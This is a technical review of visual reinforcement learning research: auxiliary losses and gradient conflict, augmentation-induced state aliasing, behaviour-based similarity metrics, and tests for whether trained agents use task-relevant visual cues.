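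Li and colleagues conclude that self-supervised losses bring no meaningful improvement when the data and augmentation are the same, but their table suggests a narrower conclusion. With nearly the same small crop, the combination of losses found by search scored 187 points more than plain SAC. DINO's loss added 125 points with the large crop, bringing the score level with DrQ's on the same crop. The losses improved results with a mediocre augmentation, but changing the augmentation helped as much and was simpler. The comparison doesn't test whether the losses would also improve DrQ with its usual small shifts.

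Results varied between environments. On seven Atari games, with 20 runs each, augmentation lowered the baseline agent's overall score. Reconstruction scored highest on these games, although it had done slightly worse than cropping alone on the Control Suite. A combination found by searching on one game scored below the baseline across the seven games.

The real-robot test used an arm with a suction cup and two cameras. The arm had to reach a cube, which it picked up and dropped somewhere new at the start of each episode. The agent failed to learn without augmentation. SAC with the large crop beat DrQ, CURL and the first searched combination, whose weights came from the simulated running task.

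One ablation shows how much relative size can matter. A loss for predicting the next features and the reward averaged the error over 51 outputs, 50 for the features and one for the reward, so the reward received about 2% of the weight. Giving the two parts equal weight raised the score on the running task from 12 to 216.

Li and colleagues compared returns, not the gradients of the two losses. Conflict between the gradients could explain some of the poor scores, but so could collapsed features or predictions irrelevant to the task. The returns also come from the training scene, so they measure how quickly an agent learns rather than how well it generalises.

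Later work has not overturned the result or shown that it always holds. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) found that a loss for predicting the next features was crucial in some environments and harmful in others, and suggests that it helps most when the reward carries little information. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that it is often hard to know whether such a loss will work, because the parts of an agent affect one another. The case for auxiliary losses is stronger in unseen scenes. For instance, VIGOR generalised much worse without its agreement losses.

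### Using the auxiliary gradient only when it agrees

In *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) proposed checking the cosine between g_R and g_A at each update. The shared weights follow g_R + g_A if the cosine is zero or positive, and g_R alone if it is negative.

A simple example has one weight θ, a main loss (θ − 10)² and an auxiliary loss θ². Training starts at θ = −20, where both losses fall as θ increases, so the auxiliary gradient speeds up training. Once θ passes 0, the auxiliary loss rises while the main loss keeps falling. If the two losses are added, training stops at θ = 5, where the main loss is 25. A gate that switches the auxiliary loss off at 0 lets θ reach 10.

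Du and colleagues prove that, with small enough steps, a version of this rule reaches a point where the gradient of the main loss is zero, because the auxiliary gradient can never cancel the main one. The result does not guarantee faster learning, and the paper includes an example where the gate slows training by moving the weights into a flat region.

The proof also requires the main update to be the gradient of a fixed loss. Du and colleagues point out that the Q-learning update is not the gradient of any loss, and their theorem allows such an update only for the auxiliary task. The guarantee therefore does not cover a critic that learns from noisy, moving Q-targets.

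In the main reinforcement learning test, an agent moved through small grid mazes and could imitate a teacher. The teacher had learned in mazes with 5-point and 10-point prizes, but the agent's mazes had no 10-point prizes, so the teacher's advice was good in some places and bad in others. Over 1,000 mazes, the agent averaged slightly more than 1 point when it learned from reward alone, 0 when it only imitated the teacher, 1 when it added the two gradients, and 3 when it used the gate.

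When the teacher was perfect, however, the gate did worse than simple addition. The agent estimated each gradient from very little data, so noise often made the teacher's helpful gradients appear to conflict with the reward gradient. For Atari games, Du and colleagues used a moving average of the cosine, with a weight of only 0.001 on each new measurement. If cosines near zero are negative half the time by chance, an unsmoothed gate needlessly discards half of the auxiliary updates.

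Gating and projection have since spread to other fields. *GTA* (2025) keeps only the reinforcement learning gradient when it conflicts with a supervised one in a language model. *AcrossVAM2.0* projects its tracking gradient. This made points in the generated videos move more consistently and kept most measures of video quality close to their values under unmodified training. In the two-weight example, gating would discard all of (−1, 2), while projection would keep (0, 2).

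### Conflict in the training scene can help in a new one

The reward gradient comes from the training scene, and this matters when the aim is to generalise. Suppose a critic has to predict a value y, with mean 0 and variance 1. It sees a slightly noisy measurement of the robot's position, x, which equals y plus independent noise of variance 0.25. It also sees the brightness of the wall, b, which happens to equal y exactly in the training scene but is unrelated to it elsewhere, with the same mean and variance. If the critic predicts u·x + v·b, the expected squared errors are

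Training scene: (1 − u − v)² + 0.25u²

New scenes: (1 − u)² + 0.25u² + v²

An invariance loss of v² penalises the critic's response to the wall. If training has reached u = 0.4 and v = 0.5, the reward gradient is (0, −0.2), and descending it increases reliance on the wall. The auxiliary gradient is (0, 1), and descending it reduces that reliance. The two gradients point in opposite directions, so a gate would block the auxiliary gradient and projection would reduce it to zero.

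| | u | v | Error in training scene | Error in new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partway through training | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| After a step on the auxiliary loss alone | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| End of training with the gate | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| End of training with a fixed auxiliary weight of 1 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.25 |

The auxiliary step raises the training error and lowers the error in new scenes. With the gate, training ends with a critic that uses only the wall. Its error in new scenes is 2, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. Du and colleagues' guarantee holds here, and it causes this failure because it leads to the minimum of the training loss.

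Du and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They compare an auxiliary loss to regularisation, which at some point has to stop a network from reducing its training error. They suspect that such cases are rare in large networks, because training is less likely to get stuck at a poor minimum. This addresses the concern about optimisation but not the problem of accidental cues, which a large network can still fit.

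Hansen and colleagues' robot-arm tests fit this pattern, since random convolution made DrQ worse at reaching in the training scene but better in the test scenes. They did not measure gradients, so the match with the example is only indirect.

A better gate for generalisation would compare the auxiliary gradient with a reward gradient from images altered in some other way. In the example, the gradient of the error in new scenes is (−1, 1), and its cosine with the auxiliary gradient is 0.71, so the gate would let the auxiliary gradient through. The alterations must leave the task unchanged. On training images alone, a negative cosine doesn't show whether the auxiliary loss is removing an accidental cue or information that the agent needs.

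### Agreement between augmentations

*Improving Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning via Conflict-aware Gradient Agreement Augmentation* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applies a related idea to the critic's own loss. Its method, CG2A, computes separate gradients for the clean image and three augmented versions: random convolution, ordinary overlay and a faint overlay. All four gradients use the same Q-target, computed from the clean next image as in SVEA. In preliminary tests with a similar set of augmentations, some gradients were much larger than others, and many pairs had negative cosine similarity.

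CG2A first gives each gradient gᵢ a weight:

wᵢ = Σⱼ gᵢ · gⱼ / Σₖ |Σⱼ gₖ · gⱼ|

A gradient gets more weight if it aligns with the sum of all the gradients. Liu and colleagues present this as a way to stop large gradients from dominating, but the printed formula favours large gradients. If two gradients point the same way and one is ten times as long, the longer one gets a weight of 0.91 and the shorter one 0.09. The code may rescale the gradients first, which would remove this effect.

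CG2A then compares the signs of the four gradients for each network weight. It keeps the gradients if all four signs agree, and otherwise multiplies them by a random number γ between 0.22 and 0.28. (The test as printed is met only when all the signs are positive, which is presumably a mistake.) If the signs were independent coin flips, all four would agree only one time in eight, so this step could shrink most of the gradient.

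The next table averages Liu and colleagues' scores over four Control Suite tasks with hard video backgrounds.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| SAC with small shifts | 149 |
| Several augmentations, plain sum of gradients | 431 |
| With agreement weights | 520 |
| With sign comparison | 726 |
| With both (CG2A) | 802 |

The sign comparison contributed most. But setting γ to 0, which removes every conflicting component, hurt performance, and constant values of 0.2 and 0.3 worked better. Liu and colleagues argue that the conflicting components carry information about irrelevant visual detail that can help the agent learn invariance. The result fits that explanation, though removing most of the gradient could also harm training by leaving too little to learn from.

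CG2A avoids the failure in the wall example because it checks whether gradients agree across augmentations. A gradient that increases reliance on the wall's brightness would help on clean images but hurt on views that change the brightness, so CG2A would shrink it. However, CG2A has no separate feature loss, so these scores do not show how the same treatment would work for losses such as CURL's or T2RD's.

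### Separating the updates

Alternating updates, which apply the reward gradient and then the auxiliary gradient, do little to stop the two from opposing each other. In the two-weight example with w = 1, a step of −η(2, 0) followed by −η(−1, 2) moves the weights by −η(1, 2), the same as a single step on the summed gradient. The first step may slightly change the second gradient, but the difference is minor when steps are small. Li and colleagues' SAC agents used alternating updates, and 11 of the 19 losses still failed to help.

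Alternating between reward and auxiliary updates can change their relative sizes. Adam, the optimiser that Li and colleagues used, divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its magnitude. If the two updates keep separate estimates, multiplying the whole auxiliary loss by ten hardly changes its steps. Searching over loss weights would then not be equivalent to searching over the auxiliary learning rate, although Li and colleagues treat the two as equivalent. In that case, their search on the Control Suite could have found the best mixture of self-supervised losses without tuning how strongly the mixture competed with the reward loss. In a separate test, they did find that a smaller auxiliary learning rate could help.

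A stop-gradient removes the conflict in the encoder by preventing one loss from training it. SAC-AE blocks the actor's loss in this way. Blocking the auxiliary loss instead would also remove any benefit it has for the features. Separate encoders involve a similar trade-off. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* found that actors and critics with their own encoders specialise in different information, so neither encoder has to serve both, but neither benefits from the other's training.

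*Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) places a small network, called an adapter, between the shared features and the target of its prediction loss. The adapter can do some of the conversion, so the features no longer have to match the target themselves. The prediction loss's gradient still passes through the adapter to the encoder, so it can still conflict with the reward gradient.

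Li and colleagues also trained the encoder on stored images with the auxiliary loss first, then continued with reward alone. With reconstruction, this averaged 672, against 595 for joint training on the same total amount of data. But SAC with the large crop and no auxiliary loss reached 776 on that amount of data. For most other losses, joint training did better than pretraining, so pretraining seems to suit reconstruction in particular.

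### Changing the weight or the task during training

An auxiliary loss may help early in training and hinder it later, which suggests lowering its weight over time. In the one-weight example, training with an auxiliary weight of w stops at θ = 10/(1 + w), so reducing w to zero moves the end point to 10. Du and colleagues' gate produced such a schedule on the Atari game Breakout. The agent first imitated an imperfect teacher, then learned from reward alone once the average cosine fell below a threshold.

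For invariance, the same schedule could undo the benefit. In the wall example, reducing the auxiliary weight to zero would let the critic return to u = 0 and v = 1. It would make more sense to introduce strong augmentation gradually and then keep it, since an untrained critic handles altered images badly. However, Du and colleagues leave losses that hurt early and help later to future work.

The auxiliary task can also be learned. In *Generating Auxiliary Tasks with Reinforcement Learning*, Goldfeder, So and Lipson (2025) trained one network to classify images and a second, the labeller, to generate extra labels for them. After each batch, the labeller received more reward the better the classifier did on its main task. On a set of photographs in 20 categories, the classifier's accuracy was 71.9% without extra labels, 75.5% with labels made by people and 76.2% with generated ones. When the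 labeller also set the weight of each image's extra label, accuracy rose to 80.9%.

These gains come from image classification, where one batch gives a rough measure of progress. In reinforcement learning, returns are far noisier, and better features may take thousands of updates to have a visible effect. The choice of evaluation data would also matter. Goldfeder and colleagues drew theirs from the training set. A visual agent's labeller that was rewarded for performance in the training scene could learn to create tasks that strengthen accidental cues, for the same reason that a gate protects them. Rewarding it for performance under held-out visual changes would avoid this, but those changes would then no longer be an independent test of generalisation.

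## When does an imposed invariance erase information the task needs?

An agent aliases two states when it treats them as the same even though they have different values or require different actions. If an invariance loss causes aliasing, the agent loses the information that distinguishes the states, and further training cannot recover it while the invariance holds. Gradient conflict can slow learning, but the information stays in the image.

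### How large is the error?

Suppose an encoder gives two states the same features. For any action, the critic then outputs a single number c for both states, although the true values are q₁ and q₂. Since

|c − q₁| + |c − q₂| ≥ |q₁ − q₂|,

at least one of the two errors is |q₁ − q₂|/2 or more. In the earlier example of a hidden goal, where moving left was worth 10 or 2, the best compromise was 6. Training on squared errors finds this midpoint only if the two states are equally common. If 90% of the examples come from the state worth 10, the critic learns 9.2, and its error in the rarer state is 7.2. A larger network or more data does not help, because the features no longer contain the difference.

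A Q-consistency loss of finite weight only pulls the values together. Let the true values be 1 and 0, let the critic output u and v, and let k be the weight of the penalty:

(u − 1)² + v² + k(u − v)²

Setting both derivatives to zero gives u + v = 1 and

u − v = 1/(1 + 2k)

With k = 1, the outputs are 2/3 and 1/3, so the gap between them is a third of its true size. With k = 10, it is 1/21 of its true size. As k grows, both outputs approach 1/2, the hard limit.

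Narrowing the gap between two states' Q-values can change the greedy action. Suppose jumping is worth 10 and walking on is worth 4 in state A, while in state B they are worth 4 and 5. At k = 1, the critic values jumping in state B at 6 and walking on at 4.67, so the greedy action there is wrong. This happens whenever k exceeds 0.2. In state A, jumping keeps the higher value at any k, because the true values of the two actions differ by 6 there, compared with 1 in state B.

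Consistency losses normally compare a state only with its own augmented views. Aliasing arises when an augmentation can make one real state look like another, for example by turning a red object green. An augmented image that resembles no real state is less dangerous, because the network can learn a separate response to it.

### What happened in the jumping game?

Agarwal and colleagues measured how different invariances help and hurt an agent in a simple game. A white block can only move right or jump, and it has to jump over a grey obstacle at exactly the correct distance. It earns 1 point per step and 100 for reaching the far edge, and touching the obstacle ends the episode. The 26 obstacle positions and 11 floor heights give 286 tasks. The agent should ignore the height of the floor and attend to the block's distance from the obstacle.

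The agents learned to imitate optimal play on 18 tasks and were then tested on the other 268. Each demonstration contains one jump, so the agents had only 18 examples of when to jump. The "wide" grid of training tasks mainly tests interpolation, the "narrow" grid tests extrapolation, and the third grid is random. The table gives the percentage of test tasks solved, averaged over 100 runs.

| Method | Wide | Narrow | Random |
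|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regularisation | 17.8 | 10.2 | 9.3 |
| Bisimulation transfer | 17.9 | 17.9 | 30.9 |
| Policy similarity embeddings | 33.6 | 9.3 | 37.7 |
| Random convolution | 50.7 | 33.7 | 71.3 |
| Random convolution and bisimulation loss | 41.4 | 17.4 | 33.4 |
| Random convolution and policy similarity embeddings | 87.0 | 52.4 | 83.4 |

Policy similarity embeddings are features trained with the contrastive loss described earlier, which brings together states that require the same behaviour. Bisimulation transfer copies the action from the most similar training state, without any learning. Finding that state requires the true rewards and dynamics of the test tasks.

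Random convolution helped greatly because colour does not matter in this game. Adding a bisimulation loss, which compares states by their rewards, reduced that benefit on every grid.

The 87% depends on the contrastive loss as well as the metric. When Agarwal and colleagues kept policy similarity but trained the features with a squared loss on distances, agents solved 17.5% of the wide-grid tasks. With bisimulation as the metric, agents solved 41.4% using the squared loss and 23.1% using the contrastive loss. They suggest that the contrastive loss is more effective at enforcing whatever invariance the metric encodes, which would help when the metric suits the task and hurt when it does not.

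### Why did bisimulation align the wrong states?

The bisimulation loss in these runs compares the rewards from optimal play. In the jumping game, those rewards depend on the distance to the edge of the screen, not the distance to the obstacle.

Consistent rewards can hide different action requirements when one task has its obstacle at position 25 and another has it at position 45. If the agents in the two tasks are equally far from the start, they will earn the same points at the same times, so the metric gives their states a distance of 0. But one agent may need to jump now while the other still has 20 positions to go. Conversely, two agents that are both about to jump need the same actions from then on, but the metric places their states far apart because they collect the bonus at different times.

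State values would be an even worse guide, because a loss that merged states of similar value would merge nearly all the states on an optimal path. With γ = 0.99, every such state in this game has a value between 100 and 101. As the agent gets closer to the bonus, the bonus is discounted less but fewer points remain to be earned from steps, and these two effects cancel almost exactly.

The full bisimulation metric, which compares rewards for every action, can also place states that need different actions closer together than states that need the same action. Agarwal and colleagues describe two tasks in which the same two actions are correct in the same order, but the rewards differ. If each correct action earns 1 point in the first task and 3 in the second, the two starting states are 3.98 apart at γ = 0.99. The first task's starting state is only 3 away from the second state of the other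 task, where a different action is correct.

### When colour determines the action

Agarwal and colleagues then coloured the obstacles and required the agent to jump over red ones and run into green ones. The agent trained on 18 tasks of each colour on the wide grid. The table gives the percentage of unseen tasks solved, with standard errors in brackets.

| Method | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Random convolution | 6.2 (0.4) | 99.6 (0.2) |
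| Standard regularisation | 19.5 (0.2) | 100.0 (0.0) |
| Random convolution and policy similarity embeddings | 29.8 (1.3) | 99.6 (0.2) |
| Policy similarity embeddings | 37.9 (1.9) | 100.0 (0.0) |

The results in the green column are not very informative, since an agent that never jumps solves every green task. Random convolution did nearly three times as well as standard regularisation when colour did not matter, but it did worse on the red tasks.

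Random convolution gives each obstacle a new colour whenever it alters an image, so a red obstacle in one copy can look like a green one in another. At the take-off point, half of the demonstrations then show a jump and half show walking on. These agents imitate actions rather than learn Q-values, but a similar limit applies. A policy that cannot tell the colours apart jumps with the same probability p in both cases. It errs with probability 1 − p on red and p on green, so it is wrong at least half the time on one of them. The 99.6% on green suggests that the trained agents responded to the ambiguity by rarely jumping.

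Adding random convolution to policy similarity embeddings raised the score by 53 points in the original game and lowered it by 8 in the coloured one. Without augmentation, these embeddings did about as well on red obstacles (37.9%) as on the original grey obstacles (33.6%), so the colours don't seem to have been a problem. They still failed on most red tasks, probably because 18 examples of a jump are too few without augmentation that preserves the information the task needs.

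### Which signals can an augmentation hide?

Random convolution hides absolute colour, but it applies one filter to the whole image, so two objects of the same colour usually still match. In the Procgen game Heist, keys open locks of the same colour, and an agent can still pair them in a recoloured image. This may be why the augmentation did not badly hurt performance on Heist in Ko and Ok's *Efficient Scheduling of Data Augmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained an agent with PPO on a single background, then taught it to respond the same way to randomly convolved images. It scored 8.15 on unseen backgrounds, compared with 5.18 for PPO alone, and its training score was only slightly lower (8.72 against 9.00).

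Shifting an image preserves the distances between objects but obscures their positions on the screen. With shifts of up to 4 pixels in either direction, two states that differ only in that everything is displaced by 8 pixels can produce the same view. This is harmless in the jumping game, where the right action depends on the distance to the obstacle, but it would matter if the agent had to stop at a fixed place on the screen with no visible landmark.

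Crops can remove objects. The crop that Ko and Ok used leaves a random rectangle visible and blackens the rest. They did not use it in games where the view follows the agent, because it could make the agent hard to find. They also left random colours out of their main comparison for games where object colours carry meaning.

Any augmentation that covers part of the image can hide objects, and small objects are the easiest to hide completely. Cutout colour, for example, covers a random patch with a random colour, which can make a dangerous state look safe by hiding an enemy.

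### Mirrored and rotated images

Some image changes require the action to change as well. In a game where the agent walks left or right to a goal, mirroring the image moves the goal to the other side. If the game is symmetric, the true Q-values satisfy

Q(m(s), left) = Q(s, right)

where m(s) is the mirrored image. This property is called equivariance. Its general form is Q(g(s), g(a)) = Q(s, a), where g transforms the image and the action together.

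An invariance loss instead requires that Q(m(s), left) = Q(s, left). A critic that satisfied both equations would have Q(s, left) = Q(s, right), so it would rank the two directions equally. If the correct direction is worth 1 and the other 0, it would give both a value of 0.5.

Mirroring the stored action along with the image fixes this problem. Corrado and Hanna (2023), in *Understanding when Dynamics-Invariant Data Augmentations Benefit Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Updates*, study augmentations that transform the state, action, reward and next state together. They call an augmentation dynamics-invariant if it turns every possible transition into another possible transition with the correct reward. For example, in a two-dimensional navigation task, an augmentation that rotates the agent and the goal 90° counterclockwise must also change a step east into a step north.

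In that task, adding one augmented transition for each real one produced faster learning than collecting twice as much real data. Moving the agent to random positions helped nearly as much as collecting eight times as much real data. Correctly transformed experience can therefore speed up learning, but the experiments did not include image augmentations, which produce observations that could never occur in the environment.

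Whether the action should stay the same when an image is rotated depends on what the rotation represents. If only the camera tilts, the physical situation is unchanged, so a robot that controls its joint torques should act as before. Invariance is then correct, which is why SADA could train with rotations of up to 180 degrees. If the goal rotates around the robot, the action has to turn with it. An image does not always show which has happened. A picture of a hanging pole, turned upside down, can look like a balanced pole unless the floor or the rail is visible. Rotating a walking robot's world by 90 degrees changes the direction of gravity, so no relabelled action makes the transition possible.

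### Why does an augmentation help in one game and hurt in another?

Ko and Ok reran DrAC, which adds policy and value consistency terms to PPO, on many Procgen games. The table gives DrAC's score on unseen levels as a percentage of plain PPO's, calculated from their averages over five runs.

| Game | Crop | Cutout colour |
|---|---|---|
| Bigfish | 183 | 13 |
| Chaser | 74 | 57 |
| Dodgeball | 245 | 72 |
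| Heist | 131 | 96 |
| Maze | 114 | 101 |
| Plunder | 160 | 85 |

Crop more than doubled the score in Dodgeball but lowered it in Chaser. Cutout colour made little difference to the score in Maze but reduced it to almost zero in Bigfish, where a fish eats smaller fish and avoids larger ones.

In Bigfish, DrAC with cutout colour also scored only 2.54 on the training levels, compared with 13.89 for PPO, so it barely learned the game, possibly because the coloured patches hid information it needed. A patch may look like empty water or another object, while the black area around a crop is easy to recognise as missing. But the scores alone are not enough to distinguish this explanation from ordinary difficulty in fitting varied images.

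Another test shows that lost information is only part of the problem. Ko and Ok trained DrAC with an augmentation that turns every image black, and it scored 1.49 in training on Chaser, compared with 5.63 for PPO. Combining random colours and crops leaves much more of the game visible, yet DrAC's score was only 0.16. The network can easily learn a separate response to a black image because it is a single input that no real state resembles.

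The black image does damage because DrAC's loss also changes how the policy responds to clean images. As Ko and Ok print it, the loss has no stop-gradient on the clean image's policy. The policy has to respond to a black image the same way in every state, so the loss pulls its responses to clean images towards that one response.

### Can an agent have too little invariance?

Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Anywhere*, trained robots in simulation with a method called Maniwhere. It aligns the features of images from a fixed and a moving camera, and trains the critic on images augmented with SRM and overlay, using Q-targets computed from clean images. On real robots, with different cameras and surroundings, it succeeded in 60.7% of trials across five tasks, and the comparison method in 7.2%.

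The agent handled new tables, new backgrounds and colourful distracting objects, but failed when the target object changed colour. Yuan and colleagues give no success rate for this test. Their map of influential pixels shows that the agent focuses on the target, which they suggest makes it more sensitive to the target's colour.

A simpler explanation is that nothing in the training set-up required the agent to recognise the cube in another colour. The listed randomisation varies the cube's size but not its colour, and the agent could lift objects of other shapes and sizes. Overlay and SRM do disturb the cube's appearance, but apparently not enough.

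The agent can ignore the cube's colour when the cube is alone on the table, but when there are other cubes, colour may be the only way to tell the target from the distractors. Recolouring the target at random would then be safe only if its shape, its position or an instruction still identified it.

Maniwhere also receives depth images. Without them, the agent could not tell at large camera angles whether the object was in front of or behind the gripper. The colour image lacked that information, so weakening the invariance would not have provided it.

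### Can an algorithm choose the augmentation?

UCB-DrAC, an extension of DrAC by Raileanu and colleagues, treats the choice as a bandit problem, in which an algorithm tries several options and gradually favours those that pay best. Ko and Ok developed a version called UCB-InDA that can also choose no augmentation. In round s, it picks the option k with the highest

Ḡₖ + c · √(log s / Nₖ)

Ḡₖ is the average estimated return after the last three rounds with option k, Nₖ is the number of times the algorithm has tried it, and c controls how much it explores.

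UCB-InDA builds on InDA, which alternates PPO updates with separate rounds of consistency training. In those rounds, a frozen copy of the policy, π_old, supplies the target for both views:

L_DA = KL(π_old(· | s) ‖ π(· | s)) + KL(π_old(· | s) ‖ π(· | t(s)))

The first term preserves the agent's behaviour on clean images. The full loss also has matching terms for the value. ExDA applies the same idea, but only after PPO training ends. UCB-ExDA runs UCB-InDA and then ExDA.

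In the next table, DrAC, InDA and ExDA use both random colours and crops, and the UCB versions choose between them during PPO training.

| Method | Heist: training | Heist: new backgrounds | Heist: new levels | Chaser: training | Chaser: new backgrounds | Chaser: new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 9.20 | 5.18 | 4.13 | 5.63 | 0.87 | 4.83 |
| DrAC | 3.53 | 3.58 | 3.07 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
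| UCB-DrAC | 7.41 | 3.76 | 3.49 | 4.60 | 0.57 | 4.14 |
| InDA | 4.90 | 4.90 | 1.47 | 5.69 | 3.51 | 4.96 |
| UCB-InDA | 9.67 | 6.23 | 4.80 | 7.49 | 1.08 | 6.45 |
| ExDA | 9.14 | 7.05 | 5.05 | 5.58 | 1.02 | 5.11 |
| UCB-ExDA | 9.45 | 7.86 | 5.74 | 7.23 | 3.18 | 6.43 |

UCB-InDA mostly chose no augmentation in Heist and crops in Chaser, and it had the highest training score in both games. Such a bandit would probably avoid hiding the colours in the coloured jumping game, since doing so would lower the agent's return during training. But it cannot protect a cue that matters only in the test scenes. For example, if every training obstacle were red, hiding colour would not lower the training return.

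The bandit also undervalues augmentations that help only in new scenes. On new backgrounds in Chaser, InDA scored 3.51 by always using both augmentations, and UCB-InDA scored 1.08. Training scores also undervalue shift in Grooten and Vanschoren's results for GR00T, where overlay did slightly better than shift on the training tasks but worse in unseen scenes. When the objects on the table were rearranged, GR00T succeeded 77.1% of the time with shift and 61.6% with overlay. Grooten and Vanschoren recommend matching the augmentation to a model's weakest category, which avoids relying on the training score but requires results from changed scenes.

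### Does it help to apply augmentation late?

Ko and Ok trained agents with InDA for 25 million steps, applying crops during different parts of training. In Chaser, using crops throughout worked best. When the crops stopped after 5 million steps, the policies on clean and cropped images diverged again. In Heist, crops slowed learning slightly, and the score on unseen levels stopped improving soon after the crops ended. Introducing crops in the last 5 million steps raised that score quickly. Using augmentation only early in training therefore seems a poor choice, since later reinforcement learning can undo its effect.

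The best timing also depended on the augmentation. The table gives averages over several games, relative to PPO's score of 1.

| Method | Random convolution: training | Random convolution: new backgrounds | Random convolution: new levels | Crop: training | Crop: new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrAC | 0.88 | 1.86 | 0.84 | 1.08 | 1.52 |
| InDA | 0.88 | 1.92 | 0.70 | 1.25 | 1.80 |
| ExDA | 0.98 | 2.11 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 1.09 |

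Random convolution worked best when applied only at the end of training, while crops, which also helped the agent learn the training levels, worked best when used throughout. With random convolution, all three methods did worse than PPO on new levels with the familiar background. Applying it late reduced this shortfall but did not eliminate it.

Applying an augmentation late in training cannot restore the information it removes from an image. Suppose an agent has learned to jump over red obstacles and run into green ones, and ExDA then recolours them at random. The frozen policy's target will be a jump for some recoloured images and a walk for others that look the same, so the agent can only learn a mixture of the two. The first term of L_DA should preserve the agent's behaviour on images with the original colours, as long as recoloured images rarely match those exactly. ExDA did limit the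 damage from the all-black augmentation. Its training score was 8.60 in Heist, compared with 9.20 for PPO, and 5.10 in Chaser, compared with 5.63.

Maniwhere usually starts randomising the scene after 200,000 steps and then gradually increases the range. Yuan and colleagues argue that this stabilises training, but they do not report a comparison with randomisation from the start.

### Can behaviour show which states to merge?

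The policy similarity metric bases invariances on optimal behaviour rather than appearance alone. Red and green obstacles require different actions at the take-off point, so the metric assigns a nonzero distance between those states. It can also be used to test an augmentation t. If the distance between a state s and its augmented version t(s) is zero, optimal behaviour is the same from both, at the current step and later.

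Computing the metric requires a good policy. Agarwal and colleagues tested how good it has to be by using policies that took the wrong action with probability ε. Generalisation in the original jumping game barely fell up to ε = 0.4, where the correct action was still more likely, but dropped at ε = 0.5, where the policy was random. The agent still imitated optimal actions, so the test varied only the policy used to compute the metric.

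A systematic mistake in the policy behind the metric would do more harm than random ones. If that policy jumped over every obstacle, the distance between red and green states would be zero, and the loss would merge them.

Policy similarity embeddings can work with learned policies when the visual changes are irrelevant to the task. On six Control Suite tasks with unseen background videos, adding them to DrQ agents that started from pretrained policies raised the average score from 679 to 739. These results show that the policy similarity metric can be approximated in continuous control, but the tasks do not test whether it preserves a subtle cue.

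### Losses that demand both invariance and sensitivity

Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What to Ignore, What to React*, train robot policies on two kinds of altered image. Their method, PAIR-VLA, creates a task-preserving view s⁺ by keeping the robot, the target object and its destination and replacing everything else with another background. This also removes distracting objects. It creates a task-altering view s⁻ by moving or turning the target in the simulator and rendering the scene again. PPO training then includes two extra losses:

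L_inv = KL(π(· | s) ‖ sg[π(· | s⁺)])

L_sens = −min(c, KL(π(· | s) ‖ sg[π(· | s⁻)]))

The first penalises differences between the action distributions when only irrelevant details have changed. The second rewards differences when the target has moved, up to a limit c that keeps training stable. PPO's ratio uses only the original images, which avoids the mismatch that can occur when the actor receives augmented ones.

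Peng and colleagues tested the method with pi-0.5 and OpenVLA, a model that generates actions as a sequence of tokens. The method raised average success under unfamiliar visual changes by 16.6 percentage points over ordinary PPO for pi-0.5 and by 9.1 for OpenVLA. The policies also became more robust to new lighting, which neither view had varied. In the ablations, adding the sensitivity loss improved robustness even to irrelevant changes.

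Those results support training on both kinds of pair, but the sensitivity loss only requires the action to be different, not correct. Suppose an action is a single number with a standard deviation of 0.1, and moving the target should change its mean by 0.1. The correct change then gives a KL divergence of 0.5. If c is 2, the loss keeps rewarding separation until the means differ by 0.2, and it rewards a change in the wrong direction equally. The task reward has to correct errors in both size and direction.

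Some task-altering views may not require a new action. Turning a round bowl does not change how to grasp it, but L_sens still rewards a different response. Task-preserving views can also remove information the task needs. If the instruction is to pick up the object beside a bottle, removing the bottle as a distractor removes what identifies the object. Like augmentation, the method depends on a designer who knows which changes matter, but it makes that knowledge more explicit.

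### Testing a suspected cue

One can check a trained agent by changing only the suspected cue and seeing whether the agent's values and actions change as they should. In the coloured jumping game, turning the red obstacle green in an image taken at the take-off point should switch the preferred action from "jump" to "right".

For a critic, the size of the response matters as well. If x and x′ differ only in the cue, the share of the true difference that the critic retains is

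[Q(x, a) − Q(x′, a)] / [q(x, a) − q(x′, a)]

where q is the true value. A simulator can estimate q by starting from each state, taking action a and then following a policy known to perform well. If jumping is worth 100 before a red obstacle and 20 before a green one, but the critic outputs 70 and 50, it has retained a quarter of the difference. The shrinkage formula gives a share of one third at k = 1.

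| Suspected cue | Change to make | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Turn the red obstacle green | Action switches from jump to right |
| Position | Move only the target | Movement heads for the new position |
| Orientation | Mirror a symmetric scene | Left and right exchange values |
| Small object | Move only the ball | Values and actions follow the ball |
| Background, as a control | Recolour only the wall | Values and actions stay the same |

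The control matters because an agent that reacts to every change would pass the other tests. The changed images should also be ones the agent could plausibly encounter, since it may react to a strange image for unrelated reasons. Pairs used in training, such as those in PAIR-VLA, are unsuitable for this test.

Repeating the swap inside augmented images helps locate a failure. If the agent responds correctly on clean images but not on augmented ones, the augmentation may be hiding the cue. If it fails on both, a simple classifier can test whether the encoder's features still contain the cue. If they do, the critic's or actor's head is not using it. If the features do not contain the cue, the next step is to retrain the agent without the suspected augmentation and repeat the swap.
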